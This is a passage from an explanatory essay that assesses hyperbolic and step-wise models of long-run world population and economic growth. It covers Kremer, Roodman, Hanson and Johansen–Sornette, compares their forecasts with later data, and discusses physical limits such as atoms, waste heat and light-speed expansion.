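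He tested the prediction on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. His population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 came from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and those for earlier dates came from the ecologist Edward Deevey. Each extra billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual growth, or 0.54 without the data before 200 BC. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires. When he estimated the power of L from the data, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and the final year. These correspond to values of p between 1.9 and 2.4 in the notation used here.

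His other test compared populations that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC. If ideas come from people, the largest regions, which presumably began with the most people, should have advanced furthest by the time Columbus restored contact. The Old World was ahead, with 4.85 people per square kilometre in 1500, compared with 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in mainland Australia. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The chance of four regions falling into this order at random is 1 in 24.

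The ranking is decent evidence that population helps invention, although bigger continents also have more species to domesticate. It is weaker evidence for hyperbolic growth. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer needed a feedback coefficient more than six times the one he estimated by regression, and the equation then gave the Americas about a sixth of their estimated density. He attributed the poor fit partly to poor figures for 10,000 BC and partly to his simplifications.

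### Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks

David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, studied world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is four million people living on $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. He set out the mathematics in a technical paper published the same month, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020).

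An ordinary curve fit treats plagues and wars as errors around a fixed path. But a plague that shrinks the economy also delays everything the lost output would have paid for. To capture this, he added a random shock at every instant:

dY = (s Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ Y^(1+B/2) dW

The first term is hyperbolic feedback with p = 1 + B. The second is a steady loss or gain, and dW is a step of a random walk. The substitution X = Y^(−B) turns this into an equation that financial economists use for interest rates, which has a known exact solution. X moves randomly, and output becomes infinite when X hits zero. The drawback of this form is that it ties the size of the shocks to B, and Roodman warns that the fit may misjudge how random history was.

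His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In twenty simulations starting from 10,000 BC, one economy exploded before 3000 BC, while others had not done so by AD 5000. In simulations starting from 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. He had hoped that randomness would make an explosion to infinity merely possible, but in the model the chance of never exploding is only about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

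The table gives his results for other choices of data. One of them uses the output estimates of DeLong (1998), an economic historian.

| Data fitted | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BC (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Output since one million BC, with yearly data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
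| Output since 10,000 BC, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| The same, with DeLong's estimates | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Population since 10,000 BC | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Changing the older figures hardly affects the predicted date, but changing the cut-off year affects it a good deal. With data up to 2000 the median was 2031, and adding nineteen more years of data moved it to 2047. Von Foerster and his colleagues had claimed that their own date would have settled down as data accumulated. The median here has moved later almost as fast as time has passed, as it would if someone kept fitting a hyperbola to growth that had become exponential.

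If random shocks are ignored, the formula for t* implies that an explosion 28 years away with B = 0.55 requires present growth of 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 percent a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.7 percent a year. The model calculates how fast the economy should be growing from its size, without separately accounting for how fast it has lately grown. With the actual rate, the same formula gives a critical date of about 2069. The gap has widened since 2019. The median curve would have output in 2026 about two-thirds above its 2019 level, but growth has averaged roughly 3 percent a year, enough for a rise of less than a quarter.

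Roodman measured such gaps himself. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many continuations, and noted where the real figure fell among them. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low figures would be scattered at random. He concludes that the nineteenth century broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history implied.

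### Steady growth with jumps

Growth that came in steps would be expected to produce runs of this kind. During a jump, growth would outpace any smooth curve fitted to the past, and afterwards it would hold steady while the curve kept accelerating.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had proposed such a history twenty years earlier in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). The paper described world output with three modes of growth, in which output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. The world economy still takes longer than 6.3 years to double because industry would reach that pace only once it had taken over completely.

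The simplest version adds the modes together. The total growth rate is then the average of the modes' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. This average rises as the faster mode gains share, so growth is super-exponential for a while. But the average can never exceed the fastest mode's rate, so there is no critical date.

With these doubling times, though, a plain sum would take industry from a tenth of output to nine-tenths in about 40 years, and the real transition took far longer. Hanson's preferred version makes farming and industry complement each other, which smooths the change but adds another adjustable number. Three modes already need at least six numbers, a rate and a starting level for each, while a hyperbola needs only three for the whole of history, so the modes ought to fit better.

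Neither Kremer nor Roodman tested their hyperbola against this alternative. Kremer tested it against growth unrelated to population, and Roodman against a single exponential running through the whole period. Both decisively rejected those alternatives, but nobody thinks the growth rate has been constant since the Stone Age, so the results provide little evidence about whether growth came in steps.

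The next table roughly compares average growth in six periods with the growth implied by the 1960 formula, using Kremer's population table.

| Period | Estimated growth (percent a year) | Growth under the 1960 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| AD 1–1600 | 0.073 | 0.096 |
| 1600–1800 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1800–1950 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 1950–1990 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

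The hyperbola fits the estimates well from 1600 onwards, which is also the only period for which Ediev praises the match. Growth rose more than sevenfold between the first and last of the three modern periods, and the formula stays within 25% of the estimates throughout. The fit before 1600 is poor. The formula predicts that growth almost quadrupled between the second period and the third, but the estimates show no real change, even though the population rose from 5 million to 545 million over those two periods. The doubling time was about 980 years in one period and 950 in the other, close to Hanson's figure for farming.

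Kremer saw acceleration in this record because he divided it at different dates. He compared growth of 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 with 0.073 percent from then until 1600. The first figure averages five nearly stagnant millennia with five much faster ones. He also found that, when he weighted the periods by length, the link between population and growth was statistically significant in most samples ending before the Industrial Revolution. This fairly answers the claim that nothing accelerated before 1800, but the jump in growth that came with farming would be enough to produce the same result.

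### How much weight the ancient figures can bear

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, made the fullest case against the hyperbola in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argues that premodern population figures are too unreliable to reveal a smooth law, and that most of the acceleration known with confidence came from one event, the Industrial Revolution. A single rise in the growth rate, however large, is about as consistent with a one-off change as with a law of continuous acceleration.

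Roodman quotes the compilers McEvedy and Jones, who openly admitted to some guesswork: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Their estimates after 200 BC draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, while their earlier ones rely on archaeology and anthropology. The margins of error that Roodman borrowed from a climate-modelling database are 1 percent for 2000, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

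Errors of this size can make growth appear to accelerate or hide a real acceleration. Growth rates are calculated from successive population estimates, so an error in one estimate changes the rates both before and after it. McEvedy and Jones estimated the world's population in 4000 BC at 7 million. Deevey, whose series Kremer printed in an appendix, estimated it at 86.5 million. With the first figure, growth over the next four thousand years averaged 0.08 percent a year, much faster than before. With Deevey's figures, it averaged 0.01 percent a year, down from 0.07 percent in the preceding four thousand years.

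When Kremer ran his regression on Deevey's series, the coefficient was 0.522, against 0.524 on his main data. He took the agreement as a sign of robustness, but it may equally mean that the ancient figures had little influence on the result. Differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point in ancient growth rates are tiny next to the rise from half a percent to 2 percent after 1800. The coefficient therefore mostly reflects the modern era, whichever ancient figures are used.

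Kremer is right that even large errors in the oldest population figures change the estimated growth rate very little in absolute terms. On his numbers, the population rose from 1 million in 300,000 BC to 3.3 million in 25,000 BC, or 0.0004 percent a year. If it had started at 100,000, the rate would have been 0.0013 percent, which is still practically zero. But these figures show only that growth was once extremely slow, which is consistent with both theories.

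Graphs can make the fit look better than it is. Roodman's most striking chart plots the logarithm of output against the logarithm of the years remaining until 2047, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line. The nine thousand years from 10,000 BC to 1000 BC take up less width than the ninety years from 1947 to 2037. Output rises more than 40,000-fold across the chart, so doubling or halving an ancient figure moves its point by only about a fifteenth of the chart's height.

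The output series do not provide an independent record either. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces how the series depend on one another. Angus Maddison, whose income estimates underlie most of this work, relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. DeLong took his population figures from Kremer and inferred early incomes from population growth, using a relationship observed between about 1850 and 1950. Hanson used the resulting series. If the population figures accelerate, incomes calculated this way will rise too.

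Roodman rejected that method because it takes a relationship from a period when people were escaping subsistence and applies it to an earlier period when they were not. To fill the gaps before 1500 in his own series, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. As a result, the series shows income per head dropping slightly between 1300 and 1400, across the Black Death, when historians think European incomes rose. He also notes that published world population totals rarely differ by more than 30 percent, partly because authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. Writing at Equitable Growth, DeLong likewise warns that estimates can roughly agree without being correct. Some estimates, however, differ widely. The demographer John Durand's mid-range figure for AD 1 is 300 million, against 170 million in McEvedy and Jones, and his series implies less than a tenth of the growth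 in theirs over the following thousand years.

Kremer had a good answer to part of this. He argued that independent random errors should hide a link between population and growth, because an underestimate at one date makes a small population appear to grow fast. He also argued that if McEvedy and Jones had any theory in mind, it was that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off, which would bias their estimates away from a smooth hyperbola. But this second defence also weakens the case for growth in steps. If McEvedy and Jones thought in terms of agricultural and industrial revolutions, the even growth they show for the farming era may partly reflect that assumption. The early record is therefore poor evidence for Hanson's steps as well as for Kremer's hyperbola. The modern figures are good, and they fit a hyperbola up to about 1960 but have fit it less and less since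 then.

More recent work has tended to divide history into separate periods. Zaccone and Trachenko treat the mid-twentieth century as its own regime, and Birchenall, in discussing Neolithic trends, likewise assumes that early growth was too fast to fit one continuous curve.

### A critical date or another jump

If a single hyperbola describes the past, the growth rate should already be rising as a critical date approaches. A series of exponentials implies no such date, so under that model growth can stay near its present rate for a long time, and its steadiness since the 1970s needs no special explanation.

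Slow growth in recent decades counts against Roodman's date, but not much against a future acceleration. In Hanson's model, the growth rate rose by a factor of about 246 at the first transition between modes and 144 at the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to between nine and sixteen days. Two past jumps are a very small sample, so they give little evidence of whether or when a third will come.

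The two pictures also lead to the same result if the jumps never end, since, as Roodman observes, an endless series of ever faster modes would itself produce a singularity. If each mode lasts for eight doublings and the next is a hundred times faster, the durations add up to a finite total, which meets Ord's condition for blow-up. To avoid a critical date, the jumps have to stop, or the modes have to stop getting shorter.

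Better evidence about the farming era would help most to decide between the hyperbola and steady farming growth. If growth followed the hyperbola, its rate rose about fourfold from the earlier part of the period between 5000 BC and 1600 to the later part, whereas steady growth would mean no change. Archaeologists can estimate growth rates from dated settlements, radiocarbon samples and ancient DNA without knowing the world total or relying on McEvedy and Jones's atlas. Estimates for separate regions would be especially useful because each would provide its own test. Roodman found that the atlas has only seven dates for the Americas before European contact, too few to fit any curve.

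A single statistical test could also compare the step model with the hyperbola, allowing random shocks in both and penalizing the step model for its extra parameters. Even without such a test, growth over the next decade will provide evidence. If world output keeps growing at 3 percent a year, by 2036 it will reach a size at which Roodman's 2019 fit predicts growth of between 8 and 9 percent.

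## What a singularity in a model says about the world

Even if a hyperbola had fitted the whole of history, its critical date would not be a forecast of infinite growth. It would support a more modest argument with four steps:

1. An equation has described a quantity well over a long period.
2. The equation's solution becomes infinite at a date t*.
3. The quantity itself cannot become infinite.
4. The equation must therefore stop describing the quantity before t*.

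Any equation that reaches infinity at a finite date must fail by that date, even if it never fit any data. A long fit to the data matters because it suggests that the equation captures a real relation, which must then end by that date.

Exponential growth can't go on forever on a finite planet either, but when it must stop depends heavily on how much the planet can hold. At 2 percent a year, every tenfold rise in the limit allows another 115 years of growth. The limit matters much less when growth is hyperbolic. Von Foerster's curve reaches 10 billion people about 18 years before its critical date, 100 billion less than two years before it, and a trillion about two months before it. Raising the assumed limit a hundredfold, from 10 billion to a trillion, therefore delays the end of growth by only 18 years. If the estimate of t* is reliable, a singularity lets us estimate when growth must end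 without knowing the Earth's capacity precisely.

### What does not follow

The argument gives the latest date at which the equation can fail, which may be long after the date at which it does fail. It also leaves open how sudden the change will be and what will come afterwards. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, keeps population finite by replacing the hyperbola C/(t* − t) with

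N = C / √((t* − t)² + τ²),

which peaks at t* and then falls. He contrasts this with an older proposal by the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza,

dN/dt = C / ((t* − t)² + τ²),

under which population never falls but gradually levels off. Long before t*, both curves are almost identical to the hyperbola. With the same constants in both, and τ set at the 32 years that Yakovenko fitted, they differ by less than 2 percent a century before t*. A century after t*, Kapitza's population is nine times as large as Yakovenko's.

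The constant τ determines how sudden the change is. If τ were one month, both curves would follow the hyperbola closely until the last year. With τ at 32 years, Yakovenko's growth rate has already fallen to half the hyperbola's rate 32 years before t*. Fitting a hyperbola to the period before the slowdown gives no estimate of τ.

An equation can also fail without the world hitting a limit or a new relation taking over. Johansen and Sornette mention that Hanson plotted his output series against the time remaining until 2050, on logarithmic scales, and got a reasonably straight line. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2050 therefore fits his data fairly well, and it has to fail before then. But if Hanson's model of successive exponential modes is correct, the hyperbola will fail only because industry has finished replacing farming and growth has settled at industry's rate.

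### How physicists read infinities

Physicists usually take an infinity in a theory as a sign that the theory no longer applies at that point. A coin spinning on a table, for example, wobbles faster and faster as it settles, then stops abruptly. In an idealised model known as Euler's disk, the wobbling rate becomes infinite at a finite time, as the coin's tilt reaches zero. In reality, air drag and friction with the table end the acceleration first. Someone with only the idealised equation could work out that it must fail by a certain moment, but not that the coin would end up lying still.

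Cosmology has a less settled example. Running the universe's expansion backwards using general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives infinite density and temperature at a finite time in the past. General relativity leaves out quantum effects, which should matter a great deal at such densities, so physicists generally expect the theory to break down before that point. They disagree about what lies beyond it, with some proposing a true beginning and others a "bounce" from an earlier, contracting universe. In a 2026 survey of members of the American Physical Society, 68 percent of respondents described the Big Bang as a hot dense state that may or may not have been the beginning of time, and 20 percent thought it was both the beginning of time and a singularity.

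Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, argue that the demographers who attacked von Foerster took the infinity in his model literally, when it actually indicated a transition to a new regime. Their main comparison is with phase transitions, such as ice melting into water, where singularities in the equations mark real changes of state.

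The comparison is logically fair, but physicists can spin the coin again and measure friction separately. They also derived the coin's equation from laws of mechanics that thousands of other experiments support. Researchers who study world population have only one history to work from, and the theory behind their curve is much less secure.

### The critical date of 2052

In the most ambitious forecast based on this reasoning, Johansen and Sornette concluded that world population and the world economy were both heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They also concluded that humanity had probably already entered the transition to a new regime.

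They used United Nations population estimates from the year 0 to 1998, DeLong's estimates of world output for the same period, and six stock indices. The longest index was the Dow Jones, which tracks 30 large American companies. It began in 1896, according to CNN's *Dow Jones Industrial Average Fast Facts* (2026), but a research foundation had extended it back to 1790. The S&P index began in 1871, and the indices for Europe, Latin America, the world, and Europe, Australia and the Far East combined began between 1920 and 1938.

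All of these series curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, so they grew faster than exponentially. To find a critical date, Johansen and Sornette first fitted a power law directly, but many solutions fitted almost equally well. They then fixed the date in advance (2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, and 2040, 2050 and 2060 for the other series), and every date gave an acceptable fit. When they added a constant to the power law and fitted the date as well, they got 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P. The other stock indices were too noisy to give a reliable date.

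To narrow the range, they added a wave to the curve:

p(t) = A + (t* − t)^z × [B + C cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)]

The wave, called a log-periodic oscillation, is regular in the logarithm of the time remaining, so its peaks get closer together as t* approaches. With ω at about 6.3, the time remaining shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 from one peak to the next. If one peak came 1,000 years before t*, the next would come 370 years before it, then 137, then 51. Adding the wave to the population model cut the typical error of the fit to about a quarter of its previous size and moved t* to 2056. A more elaborate version gave 2053 for the Dow.

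*Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, by Ide and Sornette, describes a possible mechanism for such waves. In its equation, accelerating growth competes with a force that pulls the quantity back. The quantity overshoots and returns, and the swings speed up as they get larger, which produces approximately log-periodic oscillations on the way to a singularity. For population, a limited carrying capacity would provide the restoring force.

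### How much the oscillations can show

It is doubtful that the population data contain such a wave, because the formula has seven adjustable constants and the main data set has only 18 points. Johansen and Sornette say that A, B and C should not count as free because the computer calculates them once the other constants are fixed. But A, B and C are still set to fit the data, so they help reduce the error just as the other constants do.

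The fitted wave is also small, about 8 percent of the trend, well below the margins of error Roodman used for population in 1700 and earlier. The curve goes through more than three and a half oscillations in two thousand years, and the first 1,500 years have only four data points. Johansen and Sornette also found a regular wave in what was left after they removed the trend, but they took the trend and the critical date from the same fit, so this check wasn't independent.

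In a test of the date's stability, dropping early points changed it little, but dropping late ones changed it much more.

| Last year of population data | Critical date | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Thirty more years of data moved the predicted singularity 28 years later, so it was about six decades away in both 1970 and 1999. Roodman's date for world output receded in much the same way. The ten-year margin covers seven of the eight data sets and leaves out the one ending in 1970. It shows how much the answer varied between heavily overlapping data sets, and is not a statistical confidence interval. A second solution for the main data set, with a somewhat different wave, gave 2079.

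For the Dow, they rejected most of the solutions because the constants fell outside ranges they considered reasonable, based partly on their earlier work on stock market crashes. The remaining five gave dates of 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. The two best solutions gave dates seven years apart, but their errors were almost the same, at 0.23582 and 0.23584.

Johansen and Sornette found it remarkable that population, output and share prices all gave roughly the same date for the singularity. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeLong derived his early output figures partly from population. Johansen and Sornette also tried only three dates for output, all chosen in advance, and all three fitted.

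Inflation also distorts the share prices, which are in current dollars. American consumer prices were no higher at the end of the nineteenth century than at its start, but rose about twentyfold in the twentieth. This makes a long price series bend upwards even if real growth is steady. Johansen and Sornette took logarithms to reduce the effect and also tried removing a constant 4 percent a year, but neither step removes a bend caused by accelerating inflation.

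As further support, they cited a log-periodic analysis by Nottale, Chaline and Grou of economic crises in Western civilisation from the Neolithic to 1975. It gave a critical date of 2080, plus or minus 30 years, a range that includes 2052. But its intervals shrink by a ratio of 1.32, not 2.7, and choosing which crises to count involves a good deal of judgement.

### The forecasts against later data

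The Dow stood at around 11,000 at the start of 2000. Johansen and Sornette's curve put it at 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and at 100,000 in 2026. They noted that several popular investment books of the time contained similar forecasts.

In fact the Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600, its highest close of those three years, and did not close above 36,000 until November 2021. On 1 December 2026 it closed at 50,935, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Its high for the year through 2 December was 54,744, according to finanzen.at's *Gute Stimmung in New York* (2026). So the curve was about a fifth or more too high at the end of 2020 and nearly twice the actual level in 2026. Reaching 100,000 would have required average growth of about 8.5 percent a year since 2000, but the index grew about 6 percent a year.

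Johansen and Sornette warned that values nearer the singularity should be taken with a "hand-full of salt", but this doesn't excuse the miss very well, because 2026 is still 27 years before their critical date for the Dow.

They gave no population forecast for 2026, but their constants imply that the population would grow about 2.3-fold between 1998 and 2026 on the simple curve, and about 2.6-fold on the curve with oscillations. The population actually grew about 1.4-fold.

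Sornette's later work with Hüsler also put the singularity at very different dates, 1988 when fitted to population from 1850 to 1965 and 3939 when fitted to population from 1970 to 2008. An exponential fitted the later period just as well. Hüsler and Sornette concluded that population had gone from super-exponential to exponential growth and showed "no sign" of stabilising soon. A revised version appeared as *Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics* (2014).

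Their 1988 date seems to support the regime-change reading better than 2052 does, because the growth rate peaked in 1964, before the singularity, as it should under that reading. But they chose the fitted period in hindsight, and it ends almost exactly at the peak. Someone fitting the curve in 1965 would have learned that growth had to change within 23 years, but not whether population would then collapse, level off or grow exponentially.

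### Whether anything could count against the claim

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already slowed, and they put its peak in 1970, about 80 years before their critical date. They attributed the gap to friction and finite size, which smooth out singularities in nature, and noted that 80 years is only 4 percent of the period they studied.

That percentage depends on where the record starts. With data from 10,000 BC, the same 80 years would be less than 1 percent, and with data from 1500 they would be 14 percent. But 80 years is a very long time when measured by the growth still to come. A hyperbola has infinitely many doublings left 80 years before its singularity, and population left the curve before completing the first of them.

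If rounding can begin 80 years early, it is hard to see what would refute the date. Continued acceleration would mean that the singularity was approaching, and a slowdown would mean that the rounding had begun. The scenarios for what comes next are just as accommodating:

- Humanity might enter a severe recession as it exhausts the Earth, with wealthy communities living behind fortifications.
- It might move to an economy in balance with nature, in which people value knowledge and art more than material wealth. Johansen and Sornette saw early signs in the fast growth of wind and solar power during the 1990s, and thought that a massive transfer of resources to developing countries might be needed.
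- It might resume accelerating growth by settling other planets, which would lead to a new singularity, probably centuries later.

These guesses cover decline, stability and renewed growth. They are reasonable, but they don't come from the fits, which give no reason to prefer one over another.

The best reply is that the claim did rule out a view some optimists held, that successive technological revolutions would keep growth accelerating indefinitely. Johansen and Sornette answered that new inventions could not prevent the singularity, because invention was part of the feedback that produced it. On this view, the acceleration had to end, and for population it has. They could add that physicists routinely accept rounded singularities.

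This supports the general argument well, but it gives little support to the critical date of 2052. When physicists attribute a rounded transition to a system's finite size, they can usually predict its width and test the prediction on samples of different sizes. Johansen and Sornette offered no way to make such a prediction for population. Without one, the slowdown since the 1960s is equally consistent with a critical date of 1988, 2026 or 2052, or with no critical date.

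Yakovenko made a riskier argument, that the hyperbola must break down when the time population takes to change substantially (one divided by the growth rate) gets close to a human lifetime. In his fit, this time reaches a minimum of 64 years. He also found that critical dates of 2040 and 2050 fit the data up to 2000 but not the later data, at least with his way of rounding the curve. In his own version, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030.

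The data already count against it. He used a World Bank figure of 8.06 billion for 2023. If population has kept growing by the recent 70 million or so a year, it passed his maximum around the end of 2025 and is still rising. The growth rate in his curve also peaks at 1.6 percent a year in about 1998, whereas the real rate peaked at about 2.1 percent in the 1960s. A human lifetime is not a firm limit on growth either, because several countries' populations have grown by 3 percent a year for decades, a growth time of only 33 years.

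## The argument that growth must eventually slow

The critical dates that researchers read off fitted hyperbolas have kept moving. There is another reason to expect growth to slow, which needs no fitted curve and applies to ordinary exponential growth as well. It runs as follows:

1. Each unit of output needs some minimum of matter, energy or new ideas, and better technology cannot push this minimum all the way to zero.
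2. The supply that people can reach is finite, or expands more slowly than any exponential.
3. Output therefore cannot grow at a constant percentage rate forever, and in the long run its growth rate must fall towards zero.

Few people dispute the limits on supply. Most of the disagreement is about whether output really has a minimum need for physical things.

### Counting atoms

*The future of growth* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) quotes Robin Hanson's 2009 argument that growth must eventually slow because there are too few atoms to sustain it. If the world economy doubles every 15 years, it grows by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. Our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

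In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, repeated the exercise with a slower growth rate of 2 percent a year. After 8,200 years, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, and each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies as big as today's. Nobody could fetch atoms from outside the galaxy in that time, since even light takes about 100,000 years to cross it.

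Errors in the atom count hardly matter. If the galaxy had a million times as many atoms, growth at 2 percent a year could go on for only another 700 years. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, proposed counting photons instead, and guessed that the Sun's matter, converted into light, could store 10⁹⁷ bits of information. That is 10⁴⁰ times the number of atoms in the solar system, but at 2 percent a year the economy would use up the extra room in about 4,700 years.

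### Energy and waste heat

Energy gives much earlier limits. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), worked out how hot the surface would get if energy use kept growing at 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold per century. Murphy is a physicist at the University of California, San Diego. With his figures put in, the surface temperature in kelvin is

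T = [(962 + 0.11 × 10^(t/100)) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

where t is the number of years since 2000. The 962 stands for absorbed sunlight and the 0.11 for waste heat in 2000, both in watts per square metre of the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun. The constant σ, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, relates a body's temperature to the heat it radiates, and the 33 degrees are a simple allowance for the greenhouse effect.

| Year | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming from waste heat |
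|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 0.1 percent | 0.07 °C |
| 2200 | 1 percent | 0.7 °C |
| 2300 | 11 percent | 7 °C |
| 2400 | 114 percent | 54 °C |
| 2427 | 215 percent | 85 °C (water boils) |

Solar power avoids most of this heat, because the Earth would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway, but the supply of sunlight is also limited. If energy use, now about 18 terawatts, grew by 2.3 percent a year, it would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 400 years and the Sun's entire output in 1,300. Better technology would add little time. In an earlier essay, reprinted as Resilience's *Galactic-scale energy* (2011), Murphy calculated that panels of 20 percent efficiency covering all land would meet demand for 275 years, and that perfectly efficient panels covering the oceans too would meet it for 400.

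Murphy uses these figures to show that indefinite energy growth is absurd, and expects it to end long before then. Energy growth has already been slowing for 50 years. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) estimates the limit for the economy, assuming that people could survive at most 7 degrees of warming. It finds that even medium growth would reach the limit within a few generations, but its estimates of the economy's size at that point differ by several orders of magnitude. The heat limit also applies only on Earth. Industry in space could radiate its heat there, so showing that growth must eventually slow also requires an argument about growth in space.

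### Expansion at the speed of light

Suppose that a civilisation spreads in all directions at the speed of light, c, through space with an average density of matter ρ. After t years it has reached

M = (4/3)π ρ c³ t³.

Sandberg and Manheim (2021) use this formula in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* to argue that long-run growth can be at most polynomial, meaning that output rises no faster than some fixed power of time. Reachable matter grows as t³, so its growth rate is 3/t, which is 3 percent a year a century after departure, 0.3 percent after a thousand years and 0.03 percent after ten thousand. New matter comes only from the surface of the sphere, which gives a feedback exponent of 2/3. Each doubling takes about a quarter of the time already elapsed, so each takes longer than the last.

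In practice, the supply of new matter would grow in bursts, because settlers who had filled the Milky Way would find little more until they reached Andromeda, more than two million light-years away.

Output is the amount of matter in use multiplied by output per unit of matter, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Once the growth rate of matter in use, 3/t, is negligible, output can keep growing at 2 percent a year only if output per unit of matter does too. Sandberg and Manheim show how demanding this is with a deliberately ridiculous example. They imagine turning the galaxy's whole mass into people who each produce 10¹⁰⁰ dollars' worth of goods a year. Even then, the average return over 100,000 years on everything humanity could invest today would be only 0.3 percent a year.

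### Ceiling, slowdown and decline

Slow expansion implies that the growth rate of output must fall, but not that output has a ceiling or must shrink, though people often confuse these claims. A quantity that grows as t³ eventually exceeds any fixed limit. Between year 1,000 and year 2,000 it grows eightfold, and the amount added each year rises, although its growth rate halves. Something similar has happened on Earth. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, world output grew by about half a trillion dollars a year in the 1960s and by about two trillion in 2012 (in 1990 dollars), while its growth rate fell from nearly 6 percent to 3.5 percent.

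A ceiling requires both a finite total supply and a limit on what each unit can yield. In standard cosmology the total is finite, because the expansion of the universe will eventually put distant galaxies permanently out of reach. But that ceiling is billions of years away, and the growth rate would have fallen almost to zero long before then.

Output must eventually shrink only if it depends on something that production destroys, such as coal, which can't be reused after burning the way copper can be recycled. If every unit of output used up some minimum amount of an irreplaceable stock, the total output that could ever be produced would be finite, and yearly output would eventually have to fall to zero. Murphy thinks a decline is likely, possibly within decades, because people notice ecological damage too late. He may be right, but that depends on the present state of ecosystems and on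 models of depletion, and his waste-heat calculation does not support it.

### Value without more matter

Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, objected in Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter. If people accept virtual goods in place of real ones, he argued, a shortage of atoms need not stop them from getting richer. In a follow-up there, he imagined a universe containing one person and an excellent virtual reality machine that makes whatever the person thinks of happen, and asked why we shouldn't call that person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours.

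One answer is that virtual worlds run on computers, which have physical limits. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 10⁵¹ operations a second. Machines that doubled in power every two years would reach that limit within about 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that no civilisation could sustain such doubling for more than 600 years, even if it expanded at the speed of light. But this only partly answers the objection because, as Caplan pointed out, few people would care whether a simulation was accurate down to the microscopic level, and computing limits restrict the size of a virtual world more than the pleasure people take in it.

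A better answer is that his example describes a level of wealth rather than a path of growth. Once every wish comes true, nothing is left to improve, so the growth rate is zero.

Karnofsky addresses the objection in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world now produces in a year, and that as many people as the galaxy has atoms each live a year in which every second is that good. At 2 percent growth, the economy would reach this total value in a little over 9,100 years, and 1,200 years later it would have to be about 20 billion times larger. He grants that this doesn't prove continued growth impossible, since beings with redesigned minds might value things in ways that no human can. But he finds it more natural to suppose that anyone who understood value well enough to redesign minds would soon find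 a nearly optimal arrangement of matter, rather than improve it by 2 percent a year for millennia.

Sandberg and Manheim argue that physics can settle whether growth must eventually slow. A finite region has a finite number of possible states, so the best state is only finitely many steps better than the worst. A commenter at Overcoming Bias objects that limiting the number of states does not limit how valuable they can be. Sandberg and Manheim reply that a value can affect decisions only if some brain or machine represents it, and the galaxy's storage capacity limits the numbers that anything in it can represent.

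This reply keeps value finite, but the bound is so high that it hardly matters. By its estimate, the galaxy could hold 10¹³⁴ bits, enough to write down a number with 3 × 10¹³³ digits. An economy growing at 2 percent a year would take more than 10¹³⁵ years to multiply by that number. The case for a slowdown within ten thousand years therefore relies on a judgement like Karnofsky's about how much value minds could find in a given amount of matter. That judgement isn't a law of physics, though it seems sound for anything like human minds.

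### New combinations of ideas

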